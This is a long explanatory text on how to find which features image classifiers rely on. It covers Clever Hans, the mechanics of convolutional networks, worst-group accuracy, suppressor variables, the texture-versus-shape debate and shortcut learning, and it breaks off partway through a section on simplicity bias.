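# Explaining which features an image classifier relies on when its labels are correct

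## How a network labels an image and what its accuracy measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "ship". Nearly all classifiers in use are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of arithmetic operations. During training, a computer adjusts the constants in these operations, called weights, until the network's outputs for example pictures agree with labels that people supplied. Engineers judge a classifier mainly by its accuracy, the share of new pictures it labels correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure which properties of a picture the classifier relied on, so finding that out requires a separate investigation. Psychologists faced the same problem more than a century ago, when they studied how a horse was answering questions correctly.

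In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse named Clever Hans that tapped out the answers to sums with a forefoot. Hans also appeared to read, spell and know the calendar. Von Osten had taught him for four years, rewarding right answers with bread or carrot. That September thirteen men, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, declared that they had found no trick. Hans answered strangers while his owner was away, which seemed to rule out a secret signal.

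The psychologist Carl Stumpf and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst then spent the autumn changing the conditions one at a time. Pfungst (1911) reports in *Clever Hans* that when the questioner knew which numeral was on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of trials. When only the horse could see the card, he was right in 8%. To test addition, two men each whispered a number into his ear, so that no human knew the total, and he got 3 of 31 sums right. When the experimenters repeated the sums with the total known, he got 29 right. Large blinders had a similar effect. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

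Pfungst eventually found that Hans was responding to the questioner's movements. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and at the right count their heads jerked up almost invisibly. Hans began tapping when they leaned and stopped when their heads jerked. As a final check, Pfungst gave the cue on purpose. He asked for three plus four and stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped fourteen times.

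Hans's years of correct answers were equally consistent with his doing the arithmetic and with his reacting to the questioner's posture. He got a carrot for the right number of taps however he had reached it, so another thousand questions from people who knew the answers would not have shown which explanation was right. Testing the arithmetic separately from the posture settled the question.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name of the horse Clever Hans to machine learning in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) retells their best-known case, in which a classifier recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. The tag is an example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the available pictures but fails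 where people want to use the classifier. Finding out which cues a network uses, as Pfungst did for the horse, first requires knowing what the network computes.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital picture is a table of numbers. In the usual format, described in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), the table has a height, a width and three colour channels (red, green and blue), and each number ranges from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). Many networks take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose one such picture shows a dark horse against a pale sky.

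The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across this table. A filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath it, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. This operation is called a convolution. For example, a filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. If we ignore colour, the products cancel over an even patch of sky and the sum is 0. At the edge of the horse's neck, where the pixels go from 10 on the left to 200 on the right, the sum is 3 × 200 − 3 × 10 = 570. The new grid, called a feature map, therefore has large numbers along vertical edges that go from dark on the left to light on the right, and small numbers in even areas. A layer has many filters and produces one feature map for each. Because the network uses the same filter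 weights at every position, an edge produces the same response anywhere in the picture.

The network then sets negative sums to zero. Without some such step, any number of layers could be replaced by one weighted sum. Pooling then shrinks the maps. A common version keeps only the largest number in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the map's height and width and makes the exact position of an edge matter less. The next layer runs its own filters over the whole stack of shrunken maps, so each of its numbers combines several earlier features and depends on a larger patch of the original image. After dozens of layers, a single number may depend on most of the image. Training sets these later filters without an engineer designing them, so people have to work out afterwards what they respond to.

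At the end, a typical network averages each of its last feature maps down to one number, $a_k$, and computes a class score for every label on the list. The score for class $c$ is a weighted sum:

$$s_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,a_k + b_c$$

The label with the highest score is the output. To turn scores into probabilities, the network applies a function named softmax, which raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

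$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the scores for the picture are 4 for horse, 2 for dog and 1 for ship. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The probability of the most probable label, here 84.4%, is the network's confidence.

The network's confidence depends only on the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change the probabilities, while doubling them to 8, 4 and 2 would raise the horse's probability to 98% without changing the ranking. The probabilities must also add up to 100% over the labels on the list. Given a photograph of a teapot, this network would still divide the full 100% among horse, dog and ship, and it could give one of them 98%.

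### Training, and the gradient at the pixels

Before training, the network's weights are random, so the labels it gives are effectively random too. Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on a labelled picture. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the picture above is labelled "horse", the loss is −ln 0.844, or 0.17. If it is labelled "ship", the loss is 3.17. The training loss is the average over all the training pictures. To lower it, the computer calculates, for each weight, how the average would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

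The loss depends only on the correct label and the probability the network assigns to it, not on which features the network used. A network lowers its loss on a horse photo by raising the probability of "horse", whether it relies on the legs and mane or on a copyright tag. Von Osten similarly rewarded his horse with carrots for correct answers, regardless of how the horse arrived at them.

The same calculus has another use, on which much of the later work depends. Once training is over, one can hold the weights fixed and ask how a class score would change if a single pixel value rose slightly. The answer is the derivative $\partial s_c/\partial x_j$, where $x_j$ is the value of pixel $j$ in one colour channel. The collection of all these derivatives, one for each of the 150,528 numbers, is the input gradient. If the derivative of the horse score at some pixel is 0.002, then brightening that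 pixel by 10 levels raises the score by about 0.02. For a small change $\delta$ to the whole picture, the effects add up:

$$s_c(x+\delta) \approx s_c(x) + \sum_j \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x_j}\,\delta_j$$

Some heat maps, which score each pixel for its part in the output, show little more than the sizes of these derivatives. The signs of the derivatives determine which pixels to brighten and which to darken in an adversarial perturbation, a tiny change computed to make a network give a different label. The formula holds only near the original picture, so it can be badly wrong about the effect of painting over the whole horse.

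### What a test set can catch

A network with enough weights can reach a low training loss by fitting the peculiarities of individual pictures, a failure known as overfitting. Engineers therefore keep some labelled pictures out of training and measure accuracy on those. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, spell out the logic. What one wants to know is the error rate over everything that the source of the data could produce, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of pictures $x$ with labels $y$. What one can measure is the error rate of the classifier $f$ on a finite test set $S$ from that source:

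$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With 10,000 test pictures, sampling chance moves the result by about one percentage point at most, so the test is a good measurement of performance on $\mathcal{D}$. But $\mathcal{D}$ includes every accident of how the pictures were collected. If one photographer's tag is on many of the horse pictures, a random split puts tagged horses in both the training set and the test set, and a network that relies on the tag does well on both. *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes instead*, a genetics study, likewise distinguishes this fault from overfitting, since a confounder can raise training and test scores together and the usual safeguards miss it.

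Such accidental cues can be very faint. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to tell which of three huge web collections a photograph came from. It was right on 84.7% of held-out pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of this accuracy to picture size. The collections differ in their original resolutions, and shrinking every picture to 224 by 224 pixels leaves slight traces of its earlier size. When they gave three such networks meaningless computer-made textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in one of the collections, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to that collection. At 640 by 640 the effect was weaker, with about half assigned to the expected collection, so resizing may not fully explain the accuracy. Whatever cues the network learned from the training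 pictures, they also worked on held-out ones.

Research in this field often uses two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The standard version of ImageNet has over a million photographs from the web in 1,000 classes, many of them animal species. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as ship, frog and horse. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both, using the same sources and giving the people who checked the labels the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models barely changed, which supports using test accuracy to compare them. Recht and colleagues could nearly eliminate the drop by keeping only the easiest new pictures, and they concluded that the level of accuracy depends heavily on small choices in filtering the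 photographs.

### Convolutional networks in 2026

Convolutional networks are no longer the most accurate image classifiers. Their accuracy on ImageNet rose from 56.5% for AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, to 84.1% for ConvNeXt-Base, according to *MAPS* (2026). Their main rival is the vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and passes information between all of them from the first layer on. Vision-language models learn from images paired with text and can match an image to a written class name or, in the chatbot versions, answer in words. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared all these types of model on 625 ImageNet classes. The transformer EVA-02 reached 90.1%, the convolutional EfficientNet-L2 88.2%, the vision-language model SigLIP 2 84.1%, and GPT-4o, a chatbot model from 2024,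 76.4%.

Part of that spread comes from the labels. When Kisel and colleagues had people relabel the pictures, about 38% showed objects from more than one class, and 4% showed none of ImageNet's classes. Under the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 82.4%, while EVA-02's stayed at 90.0%. On pictures with a single new label that contradicted the old one, GPT-4o did better, at 38.3% to EVA-02's 26.8%. Networks trained on ImageNet's labels may learn its labelling habits as well as its objects, and both would count towards their accuracy on the original test set.

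Convolutional networks are still common where computing power is limited, and researchers developed most of the methods for explaining and attacking classifiers on these networks. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026) trained classifiers to sort endoscopy images into eight classes. ResNet50, a convolutional network, and a standard vision transformer were about equally accurate, at 92.1% and 91.7%, but on an ordinary processor ResNet50 took 69 milliseconds per image and the transformer took 177.

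Their study also shows that accuracy leaves two questions open. The first is which features produced the label. The most accurate model on their test pictures, a small transformer with 95.5%, lost 9.4 points when they covered an inset that the endoscopy equipment adds to some pictures, while ResNet50 lost no significant amount. The test scores, which favoured the transformer, could not have shown this difference. The second question is whether the features will still predict the label elsewhere. On pictures from a different collection, every model's accuracy fell to between 78% and 80%, so ResNet50's lack of reliance on the inset was not enough to prevent the drop.

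## What it means for a classifier to rely on a feature

A classifier relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes its output. Asare, Sagoe and Kissi changed one feature in this way when they covered the inset in their endoscopy pictures and left the rest of each picture alone. Pfungst ran the same kind of test when he used blinders to hide the questioner's posture from the horse without changing the sum.

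Researchers don't always intervene on the feature, because other things are easier to measure. They may instead check whether the feature predicts the label in the data, which of two conflicting cues the classifier follows, or whether a second program can recover the feature from the numbers inside the network. Any of these checks can give a different result from the intervention.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn the definition into a number for a whole dataset. They compute a model's average loss on the original examples. Then they give each example the feature value of another example, picked at random, and compute the loss again. Their "model reliance" is the ratio of the two:

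$$MR(f)=\frac{\text{average loss with the feature swapped}}{\text{average loss on the original examples}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that swapping the feature's values leaves the model's average loss unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles. The new values come from other examples, so they are realistic but no longer have any connection to the label.

Swapping a feature's value is easy in a spreadsheet, where the feature is a column, but harder in a photograph. The experimenter has to decide which pixels belong to the feature and what to replace them with, and even a black rectangle adds something new to the picture. Redundant features cause a different problem. If the mane alone or the legs alone would be enough for the label "horse", covering either one leaves the label unchanged, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network relies on neither unless they also cover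 both at once.

### When the background matches the class in 980 pictures out of 1,000

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of birds, half of them waterbirds and half landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 980 of them. One classifier labels each photograph by its background alone and gets 98% right. Another uses only the bird and gets 95% right, whatever the background. Someone choosing between them by test accuracy would pick the first, even though it cannot recognise birds.

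If we rebuild the test set so that each kind of bird appears equally often over water and over land, the background classifier gets 500 of 1,000 pictures right, which is no better than chance. The object classifier stays at 95%. Swapping the backgrounds at random raises the background classifier's error rate from 2% to 50%, so with errors as the loss, its model reliance on the background is 50/2 = 25. The object classifier's error rate is 5% either way, so its reliance on the background is 1.

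The original 1,000 pictures could have exposed the problem too, if someone had sorted them by bird and background:

| Group | Pictures | Background classifier | Object classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | 490 | 100% | 95% |
| Waterbird over land | 10 | 0% | 95% |
| Landbird over land | 490 | 100% | 95% |
| Landbird over water | 10 | 0% | 95% |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 98% | 95% |

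The accuracy on group $g$, whose pictures form the set $S_g$, is the share of those pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these figures:

$$A_g(f)=\frac{1}{|S_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_g}\mathbb{1}[f(x)=y],\qquad A_{\text{worst}}(f)=\min_g A_g(f)$$

Overall accuracy weights each group by its size, so the 20 mismatched pictures can lower it by two points at most. Worst-group accuracy is 0% for the background classifier and 95% for the object classifier, which reverses their ranking. But worst-group accuracy is noisy when groups are small, because a single error in a group of ten pictures changes that group's accuracy by ten points.

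Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset much like this one. Their Waterbirds set combines photographs of birds with separate photographs of places, and only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 reached 97.3% average accuracy on new pictures but 60.0% on the worst group. When the task was to label hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people were men, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Both networks had labelled at least 99.9% of the training pictures correctly in every group, so the weakness did not show in their training accuracy.

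Low accuracy on one group of images does not prove that a classifier relies on a particular feature, since those images may be harder for other reasons. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tests for reliance by removing the background. A ResNet-50 trained on the paper's own version of Waterbirds, in which 95% of backgrounds matched the type of bird, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. This rose to 93.7% when the test birds were placed on plain grey. For a network whose training backgrounds had always matched, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds, so the backgrounds had caused most of the errors.

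Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network only on pictures of birds against grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned from them that water goes with waterbirds. When tested on pictures with natural backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained on matching backgrounds. (All of these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may have already made them sensitive to backgrounds.) Both networks rely on the background in the sense defined above, since changing it changes their labels. But worst-group accuracy does not show that only the network trained on matching backgrounds had a shortcut to learn from its bird pictures.

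Worst-group accuracy also depends on someone having identified the right groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still used it as a main measure, but examined what happens when the contents of a group change. In Waterbirds, the paper changed the mix of species within the smallest group. One training method had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on an original test set, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% after such a change.

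### Informative features, confounders and suppressors

In the example of the 1,000 birds, the background predicts the label 98% of the time, whether or not the classifier uses it. Fisher and colleagues discuss the general case as the Rashomon effect, in which many models can fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different variables. They propose reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a variable among all models of a given type whose loss is close to the best. If the range is wide, the data don't determine how much a particular model relies on the variable, and one has to test that model. They left computing this range for neural networks as an open problem.

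A confounder is a property that correlates with the label in the data but isn't part of what the label means. Usually some outside cause links the two. The copyright tag on the horse photographs is an example. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) created a confounder by adding a translucent watermark to 80% of their dog pictures and 20% of their cat pictures. They scored convolutional networks by AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture. Networks trained on these pictures scored 0.92 on new pictures with the same imbalance, 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, and 0.86 on pictures without watermarks. Networks trained on pictures where the watermark was equally common on both animals scored about 0.89 on all three test sets.

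Why networks take up such cues is a separate question, but it is at least easy to see how a confounder could help a network on its training data. It is more surprising that a network can do better by relying on a feature that carries no information about the label at all. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive this from a model with two inputs. The label $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input is the label plus noise $\eta$, and the second is the same noise by itself:

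$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta$$

Since the noise is independent of the label, a classifier given only $x_2$ can do no better than chance. A classifier given only $x_1$ does better, but goes wrong whenever the noise is large enough to reverse the sign. If the label is 1 and the noise is −3, then $x_1$ is −2 and the classifier answers −1. Subtracting the second input removes the noise:

$$x_1-x_2=z+\eta-\eta=z$$

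This rule is always right, and it relies on $x_2$ as heavily as on $x_1$. If we hold $x_1$ at −2 and raise $x_2$ from −3 to −1, the output flips from 1 to −1. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input.

The noise does not have to be identical. Suppose the noise in the two inputs is Gaussian, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, while $x_2$ remains independent of the label. The best rule is then to take the sign of

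$$x_1-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2$$

The best weight on $x_2$ cancels as much of the noise in $x_1$ as possible, which reduces the noise variance from $s_1^2$ to $s_1^2(1-c^2)$. With $s_1=1$, the rule that uses $x_1$ alone is right 84% of the time, and the rule that uses both features is right 95% of the time if the correlation is $c=0.8$. If the correlation is zero, the best weight on $x_2$ is also zero, so how much the best classifier relies on $x_2$ depends entirely on the noise.

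*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of a blood marker for it differs between them. A good model will use the patient's sex to correct the marker reading. A clinician who learns that the model relies on sex might wrongly conclude that one sex is more prone to the disease.

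A watermark can be a confounder or a suppressor. It is a confounder if it appears mostly on dogs. Clark and colleagues point out that if it appears equally often on both animals but partly covers them, a network may do better by using the visible parts of the watermark to correct for its effect on the animal's fur. Making a network ignore a confounder should help it on pictures where the confounder is no longer correlated with the label, but making it ignore a suppressor removes a useful correction. Relying on a suppressor can still reduce accuracy on new data. If the two noises there are independent, each with standard deviation 1, the rule $x_1-x_2$ adds noise instead of removing it, and accuracy falls from 100% to 76%, below the 84% from using $x_1$ alone.

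Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should mention suppressors. Under the definition used by Wilming and colleagues, a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so a method that assigns importance to $x_2$ is wrong. Under the definition of reliance used here, the same method describes the classifier correctly. A biologist looking for signs of a disease has good reason to require the association, but an engineer who needs to know what will change the model's output also needs to know about $x_2$. The swapping test is useful to the engineer because, as Wilming and colleagues show, it gives the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noises are correlated. Like most heat maps, the test does not distinguish a suppressor from a confounder.

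### Information that a network contains but does not use

Researchers often look for a feature inside the network instead of changing it in the picture. They record the network's activations, the numbers its layers produce, and train a small classifier called a probe to predict the feature from them. If the probe succeeds, the feature is decodable, but the network may not use it. For example, an activation with a weight of zero in the final weighted sum has no effect on the class score, even if the probe can predict the feature from it.

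Kirichenko and colleagues produced an extreme case by stacking two small pictures, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a coat or dress below. In training, each digit always appeared with the same garment. When test pictures broke this pairing, the network always classified them by the digit, so its worst-group accuracy was 0%. They then froze the network and trained a probe on its last convolutional activations, using pictures in which the digit no longer predicted the garment. The probe identified the garment with high accuracy, even in the worst group. It was less accurate when the bottom half showed a car or truck, which is harder to recognise, and the digit had always matched the vehicle in the network's training.

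Blanking out the digit would have been a less informative test. An empty top half looks more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels, so the network could still have based its label on the top half. The result with the probe also suggested a repair that takes little compute. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the final layer of a network, on a small set of pictures where the shortcut did not hold, and greatly improved its worst-group accuracy. The activations already contained the object's features, and the network needed only new weights on them.

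Decodability can also mislead in the opposite direction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. A vision transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers, called a token, and computes the label from an extra token. Huang and Chang trained probes to read the total count from single tokens, and copied tokens from the network's run on one picture into its run on another to see whether the answer changed.

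In the last layers, a probe could read the count from a single shape's token with over 90% accuracy, but copying that token into the run on another picture didn't change the answer. Probes did much worse in the middle layers. Yet when Huang and Chang copied a middle-layer token from a picture with two shapes into the run on a picture with one, the answer changed from 1 to 2, even though the copied token belonged to a shape that was in both pictures. They found the same pattern in 20 pairs of artificial pictures, all tested on this one network. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a similar gap in language models, where earlier researchers erased the information a probe had found and saw that the probe's accuracy didn't necessarily match how important the information was for the task.

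### The dispute over texture and shape

Researchers have long argued about whether convolutional networks rely on texture or shape. A person can recognise a cat from its outline, but a network could in principle label many photographs correctly using only surface patterns, such as that of the cat's fur. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested which cue networks use, starting with silhouettes and line drawings. Networks did much worse than people on these, but such images differ from photographs in so many ways that the failure could have had causes other than a reliance on texture.

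Geirhos and colleagues made images in which an object's shape and its texture pointed to different categories. They started from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories, and produced 1,280 images using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One showed a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four networks assigned every image to one of the 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either cue, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50's matched the shape 22.1% of the time and the texture 77.9%. The other three networks' answers also matched the texture more often, though for AlexNet the split was only 57.1% to 42.9%.

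When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, its labels matched the shape 81% of the time, so the network's design does not fix which feature it relies on.

These results show which cue a convolutional network follows when texture and shape conflict. For several years, many researchers took them to mean that such networks rely mainly on texture, which doesn't follow, because the two cues agree in ordinary photographs. Suppose a network gives a class 4 points for matching texture and 3 for matching shape, and never gives any other class more than 2. It would choose the class that matches the texture in every conflict, so the test would measure a 100% preference for texture. But removing the texture from an ordinary photograph would leave the correct class in first place with 3 points, so the network would not lose any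 accuracy.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction and also criticises the images. The supposed textures included colour and pieces of shape; for example, a "chair texture" contained parts of chairs. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the network had more of it to pick up. Participants answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have biased them towards shape.

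Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of feature at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from the same 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6-by-6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, meaning the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly spares strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the pictures to grey. Twenty people took the same test, with written category names in place of icons. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept.

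| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28% after the fine shuffling. Modern training, which runs longer and alters the training pictures in more varied ways, raised that 28% to 62% with the same basic architecture. CLIP, a vision-language model, came close to the human results, but EfficientNet did not, despite its newer design. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks have no built-in bias towards texture and that the older ones depend heavily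 on local shape.

The result held for 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where shuffling reduced accuracy more than smoothing did. Classification of zebras, corn and spiders' webs, among others, depended unusually little on local shape. The result did not hold in every field. Classifiers for aerial photographs lost a lot of accuracy when Burgert and colleagues smoothed away texture, and several medical classifiers depended strongly on colour.

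No filter removes only texture. Shuffling tiles also creates new edges where they meet, and it mixes pieces of the object with pieces of the background. Some modern training methods hide patches of the training pictures, which may make a network better at classifying shuffled ones. The most important problem is that the treatments were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' image measurements, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the fine shuffling left about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on texture and shape would probably have lost more accuracy from the shuffling.

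Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how well these separated the 16 categories. Their measure, $J$, is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from a treatment is the share of this separation that it destroys:

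$$SDI=1-\frac{J_{\text{treated}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

For example, if a blur lowers $J$ from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues then compared blurring, which reduces texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

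Matching the damage may not be what reversed the result. Jiang and colleagues also replaced both main treatments, using a Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter and warping instead of shuffling. Even in their preliminary test, which did not match the damage, four of the five networks did worse with blurring than with warping. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy on blurred images and 72% on warped ones. A Gaussian blur also weakens contours, so it would hurt a network that relied on fine local shape too. Treatments that do equal damage to hand-designed measurements may not do equal damage to the features a trained network uses. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the treatments, networks, pictures and measurements they chose.

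Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often could not recognise the intended shape or texture in the conflict images. Volunteers named the shape 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, their top answer matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither. The original score leaves those answers out. It also depends only on the ratio of shape to texture matches, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

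Kim and colleagues made separate pictures of contours and of surface patterns, using classes with a distinctive shape or texture, and scored how high each network ranked the right class. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these pictures and 0.77 on the older images. They also tried several tests on networks whose training should have strengthened their use of shape. Their new test showed the expected increase, but Burgert and colleagues' measure did not. This comparison assumes the training worked as intended. The new test also measures how well a network recognises an object from one cue alone, not how much its label for an ordinary photograph depends on that cue.

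Some researchers still treat the texture bias as established. Anilkumar Girija and Hoemann (2026) assume it in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* and report a new design that lowers ResNet-50's texture bias on conflict images from 55% to 30%. The 55% figure is well below the 78% that Geirhos and colleagues measured for the same architecture. Ranking texture against shape requires a way to check that two treatments removed equal amounts of each, and researchers have not agreed on one. The effect of a single treatment is easier to establish. Shuffling small tiles of an image lowers a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by nearly three quarters and people's by about a quarter, so the network's labels depend far more than human labels on something that the shuffling destroys.

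## Shortcuts and patterns that people cannot see

A network that depends on small local patterns may label ordinary photographs correctly for years, because the patterns usually go with the right label. It makes errors on images where the patterns don't match the right label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. "Shortcut" can also mean the cue the rule relies on, such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs.

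"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing, so it had learned the locations and ignored the outlines. The table compares the network's rule with two others that fit the training pictures equally well.

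| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same arrangement | New pictures, shapes moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise each training picture | Right | Guessing | Guessing |
| Use the location | Right | Right | Guessing |
| Use the outline | Right | Right | Right |

The first rule is overfitting, which people can detect by testing the classifier on held-out pictures from the same source. The second is a shortcut. To detect it, someone has to suspect that the classifier relies on the location, then find or make pictures in which the location no longer goes with the label.

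### Why training favours simple cues

The training loss does not distinguish the location rule from the outline rule, but networks don't learn one or the other at random. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain which feature a network comes to rely on by its predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the picture.

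Early in training, a feature's availability can outweigh its predictivity. Suppose a classifier computes a score from two features, $s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the sign of $s$ gives the predicted label, 1 or −1. The shortcut $x_1$ is 4 or −4 and has the same sign as the true label in 90% of pictures. The other feature, $x_2$, is 1 or −1 and always matches the true label. Both weights start at zero. The first training step changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the true label, which is 4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 3.2 for the shortcut and 1 for the other feature. The shortcut's weight is then 3.2 times as large and its values are 4 times as large, so it contributes 12.8 times as much to the score despite being less reliable.

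Further training can correct over-reliance on a shortcut in a linear model, which only adds up its inputs. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on artificial data and compared each one's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier. Linear models relied on the shortcut about as much as the best classifier did. Adding a single layer with a nonlinear step, such as setting negative sums to zero, made the networks rely on it too much, and deeper networks relied on it even more. When the shortcut was strong enough, the networks relied on it more than on the other feature, even though the other feature was more predictive.

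They found the same in pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape gave a clue to the label. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, relied too heavily on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was the less reliable clue. This may partly explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) argues that a preference for simple functions explains only the start of training. It doesn't explain why a more predictive feature doesn't replace the shortcut later, or why a network would rely on one of two equally simple features over the other. The paper explains both through the margin, which measures how far a training picture lies on the right side of the boundary between classes. Training with the usual loss tends to produce large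 margins, and a strong shortcut can make them large even when the network's weights are small.

A network's design and training settings also affect which features it relies on. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) joined handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 pictures, so that a network could use either half. Standard networks mostly used the digits, which are simpler. Replacing the step that sets negative sums to zero with other functions shifted reliance towards one half or the other, but did not eliminate shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026) found that networks relied more on planted white patches when training took larger steps.

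It may seem that more data would solve the problem. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that it can help at first and do harm later. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts the labels badly:

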